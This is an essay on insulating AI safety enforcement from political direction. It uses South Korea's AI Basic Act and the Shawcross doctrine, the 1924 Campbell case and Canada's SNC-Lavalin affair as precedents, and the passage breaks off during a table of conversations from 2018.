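# Separating political direction from enforcement in AI safety regimes

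## Who promotes AI, who sets the rules and who enforces them

An AI safety regime is the laws, officials and procedures a government uses to try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence can do. It may require companies to label machine-made images, assess the risks of their largest models or let officials test a system, and officials can investigate and punish companies that fail to comply. Governments that write such rules usually also want AI companies to invest, hire and build in their country, and often one minister is responsible for both aims. This raises the question of how independent the people who investigate and penalise AI companies should be from ministers who are trying to attract those companies. Prosecutors and nuclear regulators have faced versions of this question for decades.

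In South Korea, the same ministry promotes AI and enforces the rules on it. On 1 October 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) signed a memorandum with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, to look into building AI data centres outside the Seoul region (OpenAI, 2025). Three weeks later, Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung met OpenAI's head of global affairs to discuss the construction, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung of Science and ICT Discusses AI Data Center*. By February, ground-breaking was due to take place in March, according to the same newspaper's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*. The ministry also implements Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act requires companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), including OpenAI, to tell users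 so in advance, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. If somebody complains that ChatGPT does not comply, ministry officials decide whether to investigate and fine OpenAI, while their colleagues help the company find a data centre site.

A promotion mandate is a minister's or agency's duty to attract investment, increase adoption or build a national industry. The Korean ministry gets both its promotion mandate and its enforcement powers from a single statute. In the English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Articles 13 to 26 cover fostering the industry (including data centres), Article 40 covers investigations and Article 43 covers fines. The investigation power was a late addition. Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry added Article 40 at a sitting of a parliamentary subcommittee, which dealt with it in a day.

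The fines are small, with a maximum of 30 million won (roughly $20,000) according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. A large company therefore has more to fear from the minister's power to order it to suspend or correct a service, described in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. It also has a good deal to gain from the ministry's role in promoting AI. In November, *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026) reported draft rules from the ministry that would exempt AI data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the capital region from an assessment of their effect on the power grid.

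Any official who handles a complaint knows, without being told, that the minister wants the data centre. That puts the official in a difficult position, but none of this is evidence that the ministry has gone easy on OpenAI.

### General and specific direction

Political direction means any instruction, pressure or incentive from elected politicians or their staff about what an enforcer should do. General direction is an instruction about policy across all cases, and specific direction is an instruction about one named case or company.

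Korea's first year under the Act began with a clear example of general direction. On 29 October 2025 the science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, told a National Assembly committee that he was considering a grace period for investigations because start-ups felt under pressure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*, which also reported that one lawmaker asked for three years. The ministry settled on at least one year. During that time, the International Trade Administration says, officials will generally put off investigations and fines except where serious social harm has occurred, such as loss of life or a violation of human rights. This may be a poor start for a safety law, but the minister acted openly, the pause covers every company, and legislators could argue with it. If the minister's office called to say that a complaint about OpenAI could wait, that would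 be specific direction, even if the delay were just as long.

A head of government can also give general direction. In November 2026, President Trump's AI task force recommended that US federal agencies ease the liability of AI companies that self-report serious incidents, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *美 백악관, AI 사고 자진신고 기업에 규제 책임 완화 권고* (강, 2026).

New Zealand's *Crown Entities Act 2004* (New Zealand Legislation, 2004) makes the distinction in law for public bodies at arm's length from ministries. A minister may direct a Crown agent, the type of body closest to government, to give effect to a government policy. An autonomous Crown entity need only have regard to the policy, and an independent Crown entity takes no policy direction unless another Act provides for it. The Act does not authorise a minister to require "the bringing about of a particular result, in respect of a particular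 person" from any of these bodies. The minister must consult the body before giving a policy direction, put the direction in writing and sign it, then publish it in the official gazette and present a copy to parliament.

A general instruction can be hard to distinguish from a decision about one company if it mainly affects that company. Korea reserves some of its heaviest duties for systems that are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. Few companies train models of that size, so a minister who raised the threshold might know which ones the change would exempt. The rule would still be written in general terms, but whether it was meant to benefit particular companies would depend on when the minister changed it and who asked for the change. This is one reason to require ministers to publish such changes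 and consult on them.

### The chain of decisions

An enforcement decision is a decision to investigate a particular party, find it in breach, penalise it, settle with it or drop the case against it. Other decisions come before it, and one may interfere with it in an emergency.

| Decision | What the decider has to work out | Policy, or judging one party? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | What developers must do, and how much risk the public should bear | Policy |
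| Deciding who is covered | Where the threshold lies, and whether this system passes it | Policy for the threshold, judging for the system |
| Opening an investigation | Whether the grounds for suspicion justify the staff time | Judging, within policy on priorities |
| Demanding documents or model access | What an investigator needs to see or test | Judging |
| Finding a breach | What the company did, and whether the rule forbids it | Judging |
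| Setting a penalty | How grave the breach is beside earlier ones | Judging, within a scale that is policy |
| Settling | Whether the company's promises are worth more than a contested finding | Mostly judging |
| Ordering an emergency halt | Whether to stop a system before all the facts are in | Both at once |

Policy depends on preferences and forecasts, and applies to everyone in a class. Deciding whether a particular company broke an existing rule depends on what happened, and that company can fairly claim a hearing and the same treatment as its competitors. Korea's Fair Trade Commission is already handling an AI case this way, and the examiner who built the case does not decide it. On 24 November 2026, the examiner submitted a report accusing Apple of advertising AI features on the iPhone 16 as if they were ready when their arrival was uncertain. The examiner put the relevant sales at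 3.35 trillion won and proposed a fine. Apple also received the report, and the decision belongs to the commission (박, 2026, *공정위, 애플 '시리' AI기능 지연…부당광고 혐의 심의 착수*).

Officials have the most discretion when deciding whether to open an investigation. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, the minister may investigate on receiving a report or complaint, or on becoming aware of an actual or suspected violation, and "suspected" can be read broadly. No enforcer can follow up every complaint, so somebody has to decide whether, say, unlabelled images or untested medical systems come first. A minister can reasonably set those priorities, but applying them to a particular complaint is a different kind of decision, as is judging whether a given accident counts as the serious social harm that lifts the Act's grace period.

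A demand for model access, which lets investigators run their own tests on a system, may decide a case, even if it looks like a technical detail. Investigators who never test the model may never find the breach. In a settlement, an enforcer can properly lower the fine in return for a promise to fix the fault. The risk is that it lowers the fine for an unrelated promise, such as building a data centre, which only someone with a mandate to promote AI has much reason to want.

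The power to order an emergency halt is the hardest to assign. A halt directly affects one company and may ruin it, which argues for keeping politicians out of the decision. But stopping a system that hospitals or banks rely on can also do harm, and ministers may know things about those consequences, or about a foreign threat, that an investigator does not. A sensible division would have the enforcer judge the danger of the system and the minister supply what the government knows about the effects of stopping it, though an emergency may not leave time for this.

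### What elected politicians should control

There is a good case for political control over much of this chain. Technical training cannot determine how much risk a country should accept in return for cheaper medicine or faster growth, and voters can remove a minister who judges this badly but not a regulator. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) point out in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that as independent agencies spread, unelected bodies outside the direct control of elected officials shape more of people's lives. New Zealand's Public Service Commission accordingly tells ministers that their job is to set a public body's direction, fund it, appoint its board and oversee its performance.

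Someone also has to weigh safety against the government's other goals. An agency whose only duty is to prevent harm gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products, so it may well ask for too much. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, praises the Korean Act for treating AI as a field that needs central vision and coordinated investment, but criticizes its regulatory part as blunt and heavy on process. Readers who agree with that criticism will want a minister to be able to change the rules.

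Insulation means the rules and practices that keep political direction out of enforcement decisions, whether fully or partly. Politicians sometimes favor it for bad reasons. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, note that politicians can shift responsibility, and eventually blame, for unpopular decisions onto an agency at arm's length. For example, a minister can leave an enforcer short of staff and then criticize it for being slow.

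These arguments are strong for rules, thresholds, budgets and priorities. They are much weaker for deciding whether a particular company broke a rule, because the public already had its say when the rule was made. *Creating a Culture of Independence*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, compares regulators to "referees", and referees do not write the rules. Some schemes for grading AI laws do not separate rule-making from enforcement. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest mark only to an oversight body with strong statutory independence and full legal authority, and lists independent rule-making, investigation and enforcement as examples of that authority. A country could sensibly let such a body investigate and enforce independently without letting it make the rules.

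### How politicians reach an enforcer

A politician can usually influence a case without giving an order. Whoever appoints the head of the enforcement body can choose someone who already agrees with them, and a head who can be dismissed or denied reappointment has a reason to keep agreeing. For-cause removal rules allow dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct, but they don't restrict decisions about reappointment. The importance of appointment is less certain than it looks. *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) analysed data on 175 agencies and found that the method of appointing executives was unrelated to how independent the law made the agency overall.

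Control over an enforcer's budget influences it more slowly. An enforcer with an annual budget has to ask for funding each year from people it may have annoyed. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries and found that 88% received annual rather than multi-year allocations. Control over staffing can have the same effect. If a ministry sets pay too low for the enforcer to hire anyone able to test a frontier model, companies won't need a favour to avoid enforcement. More than half of the surveyed regulators also put no restrictions on the jobs their professional staff held before joining or took after leaving.

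A minister's instructions to an enforcer may rest on a formal power that nobody expects the minister to use. Hanretty and Koop observe that drafters of statutes in Commonwealth countries, most of which were once under British rule, typically give ministers broad discretion as a reserve for unexpected events. This power can still influence the enforcer's decisions, because the enforcer knows the minister has it.

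A regulator's location also affects its independence. Inside a ministry, the minister's staff can ask to see a file, and an investigator's next promotion may depend on someone who meets with the company under investigation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a set of proposals for Britain, would avoid this by creating an independent regulator for the most advanced AI companies. The state's AI testing institute would stay within government as a separate source of expertise, partly because of a worry that it would find it harder to work with companies if it policed them. However, a regulator within a ministry can be more independent than one in a body of its own, according to The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016), which adds that pressure is worst when several opportunities for it coincide, such as an election and a change of agency head.

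Informal contact leaves the fewest traces. For example, a minister's adviser might end a meeting on another subject by asking when a case is likely to be over. Statutes don't show how often this happens, so researchers distinguish formal independence, as written in law, from de facto independence, as it works in practice. De facto independence can be higher or lower than formal independence. Among the regulators that Gilardi and Maggetti compare, Germany's financial regulator looked more independent in practice than on paper, and the Dutch telecoms regulator less. Under Hanretty and Koop's demanding standard, an agency falls short if politicians interfere in its daily decisions with inducements or threats, or if it takes their preferences into account unprompted. By that standard, the Korean official who thinks of the data centre before opening the complaint is already a problem, even though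 no politician has intervened.

### Leniency and harshness

Political direction can make enforcement too lenient towards a favoured company or too harsh towards a disfavoured one. A mandate to promote AI mostly encourages leniency, because the company under investigation is often the one that can offer investment. It can also encourage harshness, since a minister who is building up a national AI developer has a motive to see its foreign rival investigated. Any minister may also be tempted to punish a critic, or to threaten a company with a penalty until it concedes something unrelated.

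Harshness is easier to detect and contest than leniency. It generally ends in an order or a fine, and the company has lawyers and a reason to appeal. Leniency may produce no document, as when an official never opens an investigation, or asks for test results and lets the deadline pass. The people enforcement would have protected may not know they were at risk, and many legal systems would give them little standing to complain if they did. Courts are therefore a better safeguard against harshness than against leniency. To check for leniency, outsiders need written reasons when an enforcer closes a case and a record of who spoke to whom.

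A company can also try to influence the enforcer directly. A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, or of another organised group. Gilardi and Maggetti therefore measure de facto independence from politicians and from the regulated industry separately. An AI enforcer that ministers cannot influence may still rely on developers to explain how their models work, and its engineers may hope to work for those developers next.

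## The Shawcross doctrine: ministers may inform a prosecutor but not instruct

In Britain and many other Commonwealth countries, a politician, the Attorney General, answers for criminal prosecutions. The Attorney General is the government's chief law officer and usually belongs to the governing party. The Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) runs public prosecutions under the Attorney General and usually has some legal independence. These countries could not keep politicians out of prosecutions altogether, so they developed a rule about what other ministers may say to the Attorney General. The rule grew out of a case that helped to end Britain's first Labour government.

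### The Campbell case

On 25 July 1924 the *Workers' Weekly*, a British Communist newspaper, published an appeal to soldiers not to shoot at fellow workers. Five days later the Director of Public Prosecutions consulted the Attorney General, Sir Patrick Hastings, who authorised proceedings under the Incitement to Mutiny Act of 1797. Police raided the paper's offices on 5 August and arrested John Campbell, its acting editor.

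The next afternoon Labour MPs attacked Hastings in the House of Commons, and he stood by the charge. At about six o'clock he discussed the case with other ministers, and by the end of the sitting he had told one of the MPs that he would withdraw the charge. This timetable comes from a hostile Conservative MP, Sir Robert Horne, whose speech is in Hansard, the official record of debates. A week later the prosecution offered no evidence and the court discharged Campbell.

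According to Hansard (1924), Hastings told the House on 30 September that Campbell was only standing in for a sick editor and had not written the article. Campbell had also won a medal for gallantry in the war and come home disabled, and Hastings thought a jury might well refuse to hold such a man responsible. He added that the Communist party wanted a martyr. He also said that nobody had tried to influence him. Horne said scornfully that a few hours was not long for the thorough inquiries Hastings described, and that the *Workers' Weekly* had since reported that Campbell commissioned the article himself and sat on the party's Political Bureau. He said a good war record might shorten a sentence but had no bearing on whether to charge.

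Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, made things worse by telling the House that he "was not consulted" about either the charge or its withdrawal. The Cabinet secretary privately called this "a bloody lie", according to Lord Lexden in *Legal jeopardy*. On 8 October MacDonald explained that he had only meant to deny giving directions (Hansard, 1924). That day the Commons voted by a majority of 166 for a select committee to investigate. MacDonald had refused to accept one, and Parliament dissolved the next day. Labour lost the election that followed.

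The new prime minister, the Conservative Stanley Baldwin, then revealed that Labour ministers had left on file a standing instruction that the Attorney General direct no political prosecution without the Cabinet's approval. Baldwin called this unconstitutional and "subversive of the administration of justice", and had it struck out, according to Hansard (1924). The Spectator (1924) pointed out that MacDonald had told voters the Cabinet issued no instructions. The instruction was general and named no case, but it would have given ministers a veto over each political prosecution.

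It is less clear whether ministers interfered in Campbell's own case. MacDonald claimed, in a speech reported in Papers Past, that they had only given their opinions, that he had opposed withdrawing the prosecution, and that they then told Hastings to do as he liked. Lexden, a Conservative peer with no obvious reason to protect Labour, thinks MacDonald agreed to the withdrawal but that Hastings made the decision. Baldwin refused to hold an inquiry, saying the voters had settled the matter. So nobody established whether Hastings changed his mind because of the Cabinet, the angry backbenchers or Campbell's war record.

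The two parties were closer than the row suggested. On 18 December Baldwin accepted that when a prosecution involved public policy, the Attorney General had a duty to find out the government's views. According to The Spectator, MacDonald replied that this was essentially his own position. Both sides now agreed that ministers could speak to the Attorney General about a case, but they had not agreed how.

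### What Shawcross said in 1951

Sir Hartley Shawcross, Attorney General in a later Labour government, gave that account on 29 January 1951. A Labour backbencher had used an evening debate to ask why he had prosecuted striking gas workers but not master printers, and how far he took directions from his colleagues. His reply, in Hansard (1951), is the source of what lawyers now call the Shawcross doctrine. It contains five rules:

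1. The Attorney General must learn the relevant facts, including the effect of a prosecution on public morale and order and anything else that bears on public policy.
2. He may consult other ministers in order to learn them, though he need not. Shawcross cited a predecessor, Lord Simon, who thought that an Attorney General who never did so would sometimes be a fool.
3. Ministers may inform him of considerations that might affect his decision. Their help "must not consist, in telling him what that decision ought to be".
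4. Ministers may not put him under pressure.
5. He may not shift the responsibility onto them. Where wider political considerations bear on a case, he alone judges their weight.

Shawcross also said that an Attorney General must completely disregard how a decision would affect his own political fortunes, his party's or the government's. This rule applies even if no minister has said anything about the case. Simon had said that an Attorney General should refuse orders to prosecute, and Shawcross added that he should also refuse orders not to prosecute. The Campbell case had shown that this addition was needed.

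The doctrine is widely cited but has a modest legal basis. It began as a politician's favourable account of his own conduct, given to a sympathetic House. It is a constitutional convention, so politicians treat it as binding but courts generally do not enforce it, according to a 2019 commentary from the University of Toronto Faculty of Law. Shawcross did not define pressure or require anyone to record what ministers said, but he accepted that he was answerable to the House for every decision the DPP made, so MPs could at least demand an explanation.

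### Evidence first, then the public interest

To decide whether to charge, prosecutors in these countries first ask whether the evidence gives a realistic prospect of conviction. If it does, they ask whether a prosecution would be in the public interest. Shawcross already worked this way. In most cases, he said, he only had to examine the evidence, and it was wrong to put someone on trial on mere suspicion. But he denied that Britain had ever had a rule that suspected offences must automatically be prosecuted. Almost every day he decided that a warning would do, even where the suspect had admitted guilt.

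A minister has little to contribute to the evidential stage, because a lawyer is better placed to judge whether the documents and witnesses are good enough. At the public interest stage a minister may know a great deal, because a trial can have consequences far beyond the courtroom. Shawcross's examples came mostly from strikes, some of which were crimes under a wartime order still in force. Prosecuting too early could wreck negotiations or turn strikers into martyrs, but never prosecuting would bring the law into disrepute.

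The same examples show how hard it is to keep party politics out. Shawcross justified the gas prosecution by the hardship the strike had caused, but also by saying that Communists wanted the strike to continue, which must have sounded like a political reason to a Communist. In the printers' dispute he ordered police inquiries with a view to prosecuting leaders on both sides, and the dispute ended. He insisted that he would never use the threat of criminal action as "a kind of pawn in industrial relations", but he also recalled, with apparent approval, that Lord Birkenhead had once withdrawn proceedings when the accused promised to go back to work. Birkenhead's bargain at least concerned the offence itself, whereas a bargain to lower a fine in return for a data centre would not.

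The order of the stages limits what a minister can achieve. A policy reason can't make up for missing evidence, so information from a minister can never properly justify a trial when the case is weak, but it can justify dropping a strong case. A prosecutor who follows the test is therefore better protected against political pressure to prosecute than against pressure not to.

In August 1929, Australia's federal opposition attacked Prime Minister Stanley Bruce over the withdrawal of a prosecution against a colliery owner named Brown. Bruce had suggested that both parties to a conference on the coal industry had consented, according to a speaker in Historic Hansard (1929), but the miners' general secretary denied it. Bruce wanted the conference to succeed, so he was a poor judge of whether industrial peace, though a legitimate public interest, justified dropping the case.

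### From convention to statute

Canada put the relationship between the Attorney General and the prosecutor into law in 2006. The Government of Canada planned to give a new Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) the final decision on whether to prosecute federal offences, unless the Attorney General instructed otherwise in writing and in public. The Attorney General can still order the DPP to drop a case, but must publish the order in the *Canada Gazette*. When MPs asked about directions in particular cases in 2009, the acting DPP replied that the Attorney General was well aware of this requirement (openparliament.ca, 2009).

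Justice Canada's *Director of Public Prosecutions Act* (2006) also protects the Director who receives the order. The Attorney General proposes up to ten lawyers to a selection committee, which includes a nominee of each recognised party in the House of Commons and narrows the list to three. The Attorney General then chooses one, subject to a parliamentary committee's approval. The Director serves seven years and cannot be reappointed, so ministers cannot use a second term as an incentive. The government can remove the Director early only for cause and with the support of a Commons resolution, and it cannot reduce the Director's pay.

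According to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law, no Attorney General had issued a directive about a specific prosecution by 2019. Publicity may deter interference, or the pressure may have shifted from the DPP to the Attorney General, who can instruct the DPP. The DPP has secure tenure, but the prime minister can dismiss the Attorney General at any time. The Act also allows publication of a directive to be delayed, possibly until the prosecution is over, when an objection may come too late to matter.

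The information that leads up to a directive stays private. The DPP must tell the Attorney General about any prosecution that raises important questions of general interest. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Duty to Inform the Attorney General under Section 13* (2023) lists examples such as environmental cases of national importance and major frauds in the capital markets. The document is a good example of general direction because David Lametti, then Attorney General, consulted the DPP, signed it and had it put online. But the notices it requires are confidential, though the Attorney General may share them with others to get advice. The public would see an instruction to drop a case but not the conversations that produced it, or the ones that ended without an instruction.

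Australia's Director of Public Prosecutions Act 1983 takes a similar approach. The federal Attorney General may give the Director written directions or guidelines, including on particular cases, but must consult the Director first. The Attorney General must then publish the directions or guidelines in the official gazette and present them to parliament.

England relies more on agreements between the people involved. The Attorney General's Office's *Protocol between the Attorney General and the Prosecuting Departments*, now withdrawn, made the Attorney General responsible for both safeguarding prosecutors' independence and supervising their work. Its successor, the Office's *Framework agreement between the Law Officers and the Director of Public Prosecutions*, keeps this supervision, known as superintendence. The Director writes the code that prosecutors follow when deciding whether to charge,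 and consults the Attorney General and then the public before changing it. Ministers can thus openly influence the policy that applies to all cases.

England and Canada differ over when the Attorney General hears about a case. Canada's DPP notifies the Attorney General before starting or discontinuing an important prosecution, so that there is time to react. In October 2025, after a spying prosecution collapsed in Britain, the government told Parliament that prosecutors who drop a case for lack of evidence must inform the Attorney General after deciding to do so. Westminster Brief's *Alleged Spying Case* reproduces the answer, which added that no Law Officer had intervened after consenting to the charges eighteen months earlier. Telling a minister afterwards makes it much harder for the minister to interfere, but it also removes any chance for the minister to catch a mistake. That loss is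 smaller when prosecutors drop a case for lack of evidence than when they drop it on public interest grounds.

Canada's Supreme Court has given the principle constitutional force. *Krieger v Law Society of Alberta* (2002) arose when a professional body wanted to discipline a prosecutor who had been slow to disclose evidence to the defence in a murder case. The court allowed discipline for dishonesty or bad faith, but protected core decisions, such as whether to bring, continue or drop a charge, from outside interference. It held that the Attorney General must make these decisions "fully independent from the political pressures of the government", and that this was especially important because Canadian Attorneys General sit in the Cabinet. In *R v Cawthorne* (2016), the court applied the principle to the defence minister's role in military prosecutions.

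The same court made the principle difficult to enforce. In *Cawthorne* it strongly presumed that ministers in this position act without partisan motives, and it declined to question a prosecutor's view of the public interest. A Canadian judge is therefore unlikely to discover political interference unless someone produces a document or comes forward. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law commentary sensibly concludes that prosecutors should publish reasons for their most important decisions, since courts that defer so heavily will not punish them for candour.

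### Who may speak first, and how often

Shawcross described an Attorney General consulting ministers but did not say whether ministers could approach the Attorney General uninvited. Lawyers have disagreed about this ever since, most bitterly over the Canadian government's approaches to its Attorney General about the engineering company SNC-Lavalin. The Toronto commentary interprets the doctrine, along with some recent British practice, as leaving it to the Attorney General to ask for ministers' views.

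The objection to this reading is that nobody can ask about a danger they have never heard of. A minister who knows that a trial would expose an intelligence source ought to say so. Some scholars go further and would make consultation a duty whenever ministers are likely to hold important information, which is close to Baldwin's position in 1924. But an unexpected visit from the prime minister puts pressure on the Attorney General, whatever the prime minister says. Putting the information in a letter would largely address both concerns, because the Attorney General would get the facts, there would be a record, and the minister would have no meeting at which to ask how the case is going.

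Lawyers also disagree about what counts as pressure. John Edwards, the leading historian of the office, thought it improper for ministers even to offer an opinion on how the Attorney General should decide. Others accept vigorous argument so long as nobody threatens the Attorney General's position or offers a reward. By MacDonald's own account, members of his Cabinet expressed opinions, so the Cabinet fails Edwards's standard, though it may meet the looser one.

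Repetition is hard to judge by either standard. A minister who comes back with new facts is still informing, but one who repeats an argument the Attorney General has already considered and rejected adds no information, and the Attorney General will reasonably wonder what happens after another refusal. It is therefore more useful to ask what changed between approaches than to count them, since Hastings reversed himself after a single meeting.

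### One minister or two

In Canada the same person is both Minister of Justice and Attorney General. The Minister of Justice makes policy and defends it in Cabinet, where colleagues' support is useful, but the Attorney General must be ready to disappoint those colleagues. England divides the jobs, and under the withdrawn protocol the Attorney General attended Cabinet only when relevant business was on the agenda. As early as the Campbell affair, The Spectator (1924) noted that people had often suggested keeping the Attorney General out of Cabinet altogether.

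Some British MPs thought that even this division left too much politics in the office. In 2007, after controversies including the end of a bribery investigation into the arms company BAE Systems, the Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Fifth Report* called for reform and cited Shawcross among those who had complained that the office offended the separation of powers. The *Fourth Report* of its successor, the Justice Committee, recalled that the earlier committee had wanted an official outside party politics to take over the legal work and a minister in the Ministry of Justice to do the rest. The earlier committee accepted that ministers must give prosecutors some policy direction, but found the secrecy around the Attorney General's part in individual decisions unsatisfactory. Britain kept the Attorney General as a political minister.

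There are two good arguments for leaving the office of Attorney General with a politician. First, somebody has to answer to parliament for decisions that courts will barely review, and Canada's DPP cannot do so because the DPP has no seat there. Second, moving the Attorney General out of the Cabinet achieves less than it seems. The Attorney General would probably still be an MP from the governing party whom the prime minister could replace, as Theresa May replaced hers in 2018. But a Justice Minister who is also Attorney General may have to enforce the law against the wishes of colleagues whose votes the minister needs for a bill, and separation removes that conflict. The case for separation is stronger when the minister's other job is to court the companies under investigation.

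### A regulator that imposes fines

Most AI enforcement is civil, so a regulator may investigate and fine a company, but nobody faces prison. Much of Shawcross's rule fits this setting well. A technology minister can pass on what the government knows without suggesting what the regulator should do about it. The regulator can make one named official responsible for the decision, and that official can refuse to share the responsibility. Written and published directions suit a regulator as well as a DPP. New Zealand's Crown Entities Act is stricter than the Canadian statute because it gives ministers no power to issue specific directions.

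A prosecutor only brings a case, and an independent court decides guilt and sentence. Many regulators do all three, so a minister who sways the regulator can affect the verdict and the fine as well as the charge. Regulators should therefore ignore public interest arguments when deciding whether a company broke the rule, though they may consider them when deciding whether to open a case or accept a settlement.

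A civil regulator's investigations are also more exposed to ministers than police investigations are. Canadian police investigate independently of both prosecutors and ministers, so the Public Prosecution Service of Canada normally keeps investigations out of its notices to the Attorney General. A civil regulator usually has its investigators and decision-makers under one head. If that head must warn the minister about important cases, as the DPP must, the minister may learn of an investigation before the company does.

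Shawcross also relied on private citizens to guard against leniency, since any of them could start a prosecution if the Attorney General, the DPP and the police all neglected their duty. He mentioned a recent murder case in which someone had prosecuted privately after he declined to charge, although the magistrates dismissed the case. The safeguard was never complete. Canada's DPP, for example, can take over a private prosecution or have it stayed. But a person harmed by an AI system generally cannot fine the developer if the regulator won't. The nearest substitute is a right to ask a court to review the regulator's reasons for closing a complaint.

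The Attorney General is the hardest part of the Shawcross doctrine to reproduce in an AI safety regime. The doctrine governs what other ministers may say to the Attorney General, and it assumes that the Attorney General has a separate duty to the law and a professional reputation to lose. A rule about conversations between ministers cannot help where one minister holds both the political and the enforcement role, as in South Korea.

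## SNC-Lavalin, Canada 2018 to 2019: jobs as an argument against prosecution

In 2018 Canada's Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) wanted to put SNC-Lavalin, a large Montreal engineering company, on trial for bribery and fraud. The prime minister, Justin Trudeau, feared that a conviction would eliminate thousands of jobs, so he wanted a settlement. The DPP had a fixed term and was very hard to dismiss. Trudeau's ministers and advisers therefore lobbied the Attorney General, Jody Wilson-Raybould, who could overrule the DPP and whom Trudeau could replace at any time.

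### A law the company had asked for

In February 2015, police charged SNC-Lavalin with paying about C$48 million in bribes to officials in Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and defrauding Libyan organisations of about C$130 million between 2001 and 2011. A conviction would bar the company from federal contracts for ten years, according to the *Trudeau II Report* (2019) from Canada's Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner.

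In early 2016 SNC-Lavalin began lobbying for Canada to adopt remediation agreements, which other countries call deferred prosecution agreements. Under such an agreement, the prosecutor suspends the charges against a company while it meets agreed conditions, such as paying a penalty, and the company avoids conviction if it meets them. SNC-Lavalin's executives proposed the idea to Trudeau, who asked an adviser, Mathieu Bouchard, to study it and to look for a way to resolve the company's own troubles.

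The government consulted the public in late 2017. On 2 February 2018, before the government had published the results, the company gave the finance minister's office a confidential paper asking for the change to go into the budget. The government announced the change in the budget on 27 February, and Parliament passed it in June as part of a long budget bill that the Commons justice committee never examined. Wilson-Raybould thought her colleagues were rushing and declined to promote the change.

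Trudeau's lawyers later denied that SNC-Lavalin was the main reason for the scheme, saying that the whole industry wanted it and comparable countries already had one. But Wilson-Raybould's chief of staff wrote in her notes that Trudeau's principal secretary, Gerald Butts, had told her the government set up the scheme so that SNC-Lavalin could use it. Even if Butts was right, this was legitimate general direction, because the law applied to every company and Parliament voted on it. The law did not entitle SNC-Lavalin to an agreement, because a prosecutor has to decide whether to offer one and the Attorney General has to consent.

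### What the prosecutor may not consider

One stated purpose of the new law is to spare employees, customers and pensioners who did nothing wrong. But if a company is accused of bribing foreign officials, the prosecutor "must not consider the national economic interest", relations with another country or the identity of the company, under section 715.32(3) of the Criminal Code (quoted in Slaw's *The SNC-Lavalin Controversy in IV?*). The drafters modelled this provision on an OECD convention against bribery. The reason for such a rule is fairly clear. When a company wins a foreign contract through bribery, its home country gets the profits and jobs while most of the harm occurs abroad, so almost any prosecution will look bad for the national economy.

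One of the charges against SNC-Lavalin fell under this bar, yet ministers kept talking about jobs. Trudeau's lawyers argued that "national economic interest" does not include harm to innocent employees, pensioners and shareholders. Witnesses cited a newspaper column by a former head of the OECD, who recalled that the phrase was meant to stop countries from excusing bribery for the sake of their exports and did not recall anyone discussing jobs. The lawyers' argument has some force, because if the bar excluded every harm to employees, the law's stated purpose would mean little in foreign-bribery cases. A lawyer who testified to MPs called this a "logical paradox".

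The Ethics Commissioner, Mario Dion, was not persuaded, and pointed to a 2017 English judgment that approved a similar agreement with the engine maker Rolls-Royce. The judge accepted that a conviction would hurt employees, pensioners and suppliers, but said that none of this determined his decision and that the national economic interest was irrelevant. Trudeau's lawyers thought the same passage helped them, because the judge had at least considered those groups. Dion left the question open.

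One could draw the line between harm to particular people and loss to the economy as a whole. If SNC-Lavalin lost its federal contracts, a competitor would presumably win them and need engineers, so SNC-Lavalin's employees might suffer badly while the country lost little. But Trudeau's side also warned of the headquarters leaving Montreal and of damage spreading to other sectors, which is much closer to what the law forbids.

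### Fifteen conversations

On 4 September 2018 the DPP, Kathleen Roussel, told the company that she would not offer it an agreement. She also sent Wilson-Raybould the confidential notice that the law requires in important cases, and one of Wilson-Raybould's advisers forwarded it to the offices of the prime minister and the finance minister. Wilson-Raybould consulted her department and several former Attorneys General. By 11 September her staff had told her deputy minister that she would not intervene.

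Wilson-Raybould later testified to MPs on the House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights (*JUST Committee Meeting*, 2019). Her evidence and Dion's findings together give dates for at least fifteen conversations about the case that she or her staff had with other parts of the government after the DPP's refusal.

| Date (2018) | Who spoke to whom | What they argued or asked |
|---|---|---|
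| 6 and 11 September | Ben Chin, the finance minister's chief of staff, to her staff | The company would leave Montreal, and Quebec was holding an election |
| 16 September | Bouchard and Elder Marques, Trudeau's advisers, to her chief of staff | Job losses, the election, and whether the DPP might take outside advice |
| 17 September | Trudeau and Michael Wernick, head of the civil service, to her | Jobs, a move to London, the election, and the need for a "solution" |
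| 19 September | Wernick to her; Bill Morneau, the finance minister, to her; Bouchard and Marques to her chief of staff | Jobs, and whether someone could approach the DPP informally |
| 20 September | Chin and a colleague to her chief of staff | A remediation agreement |
| About 14 October | Scott Brison, another minister, to her | The company's concerns |
| 18 and 26 October | Bouchard to her chief of staff | An outside legal opinion, and stepping into the company's court case |
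| 22 November | Bouchard and Marques to her | Advice from an eminent lawyer |
| 5 December | Butts to her | The same |
| 18 December | Butts and Katie Telford, Trudeau's chief of staff, to her chief of staff | Why she had not acted, jobs, and the coming federal election |
| 19 December | Wernick to her, by telephone | Trudeau's determination to get an agreement |

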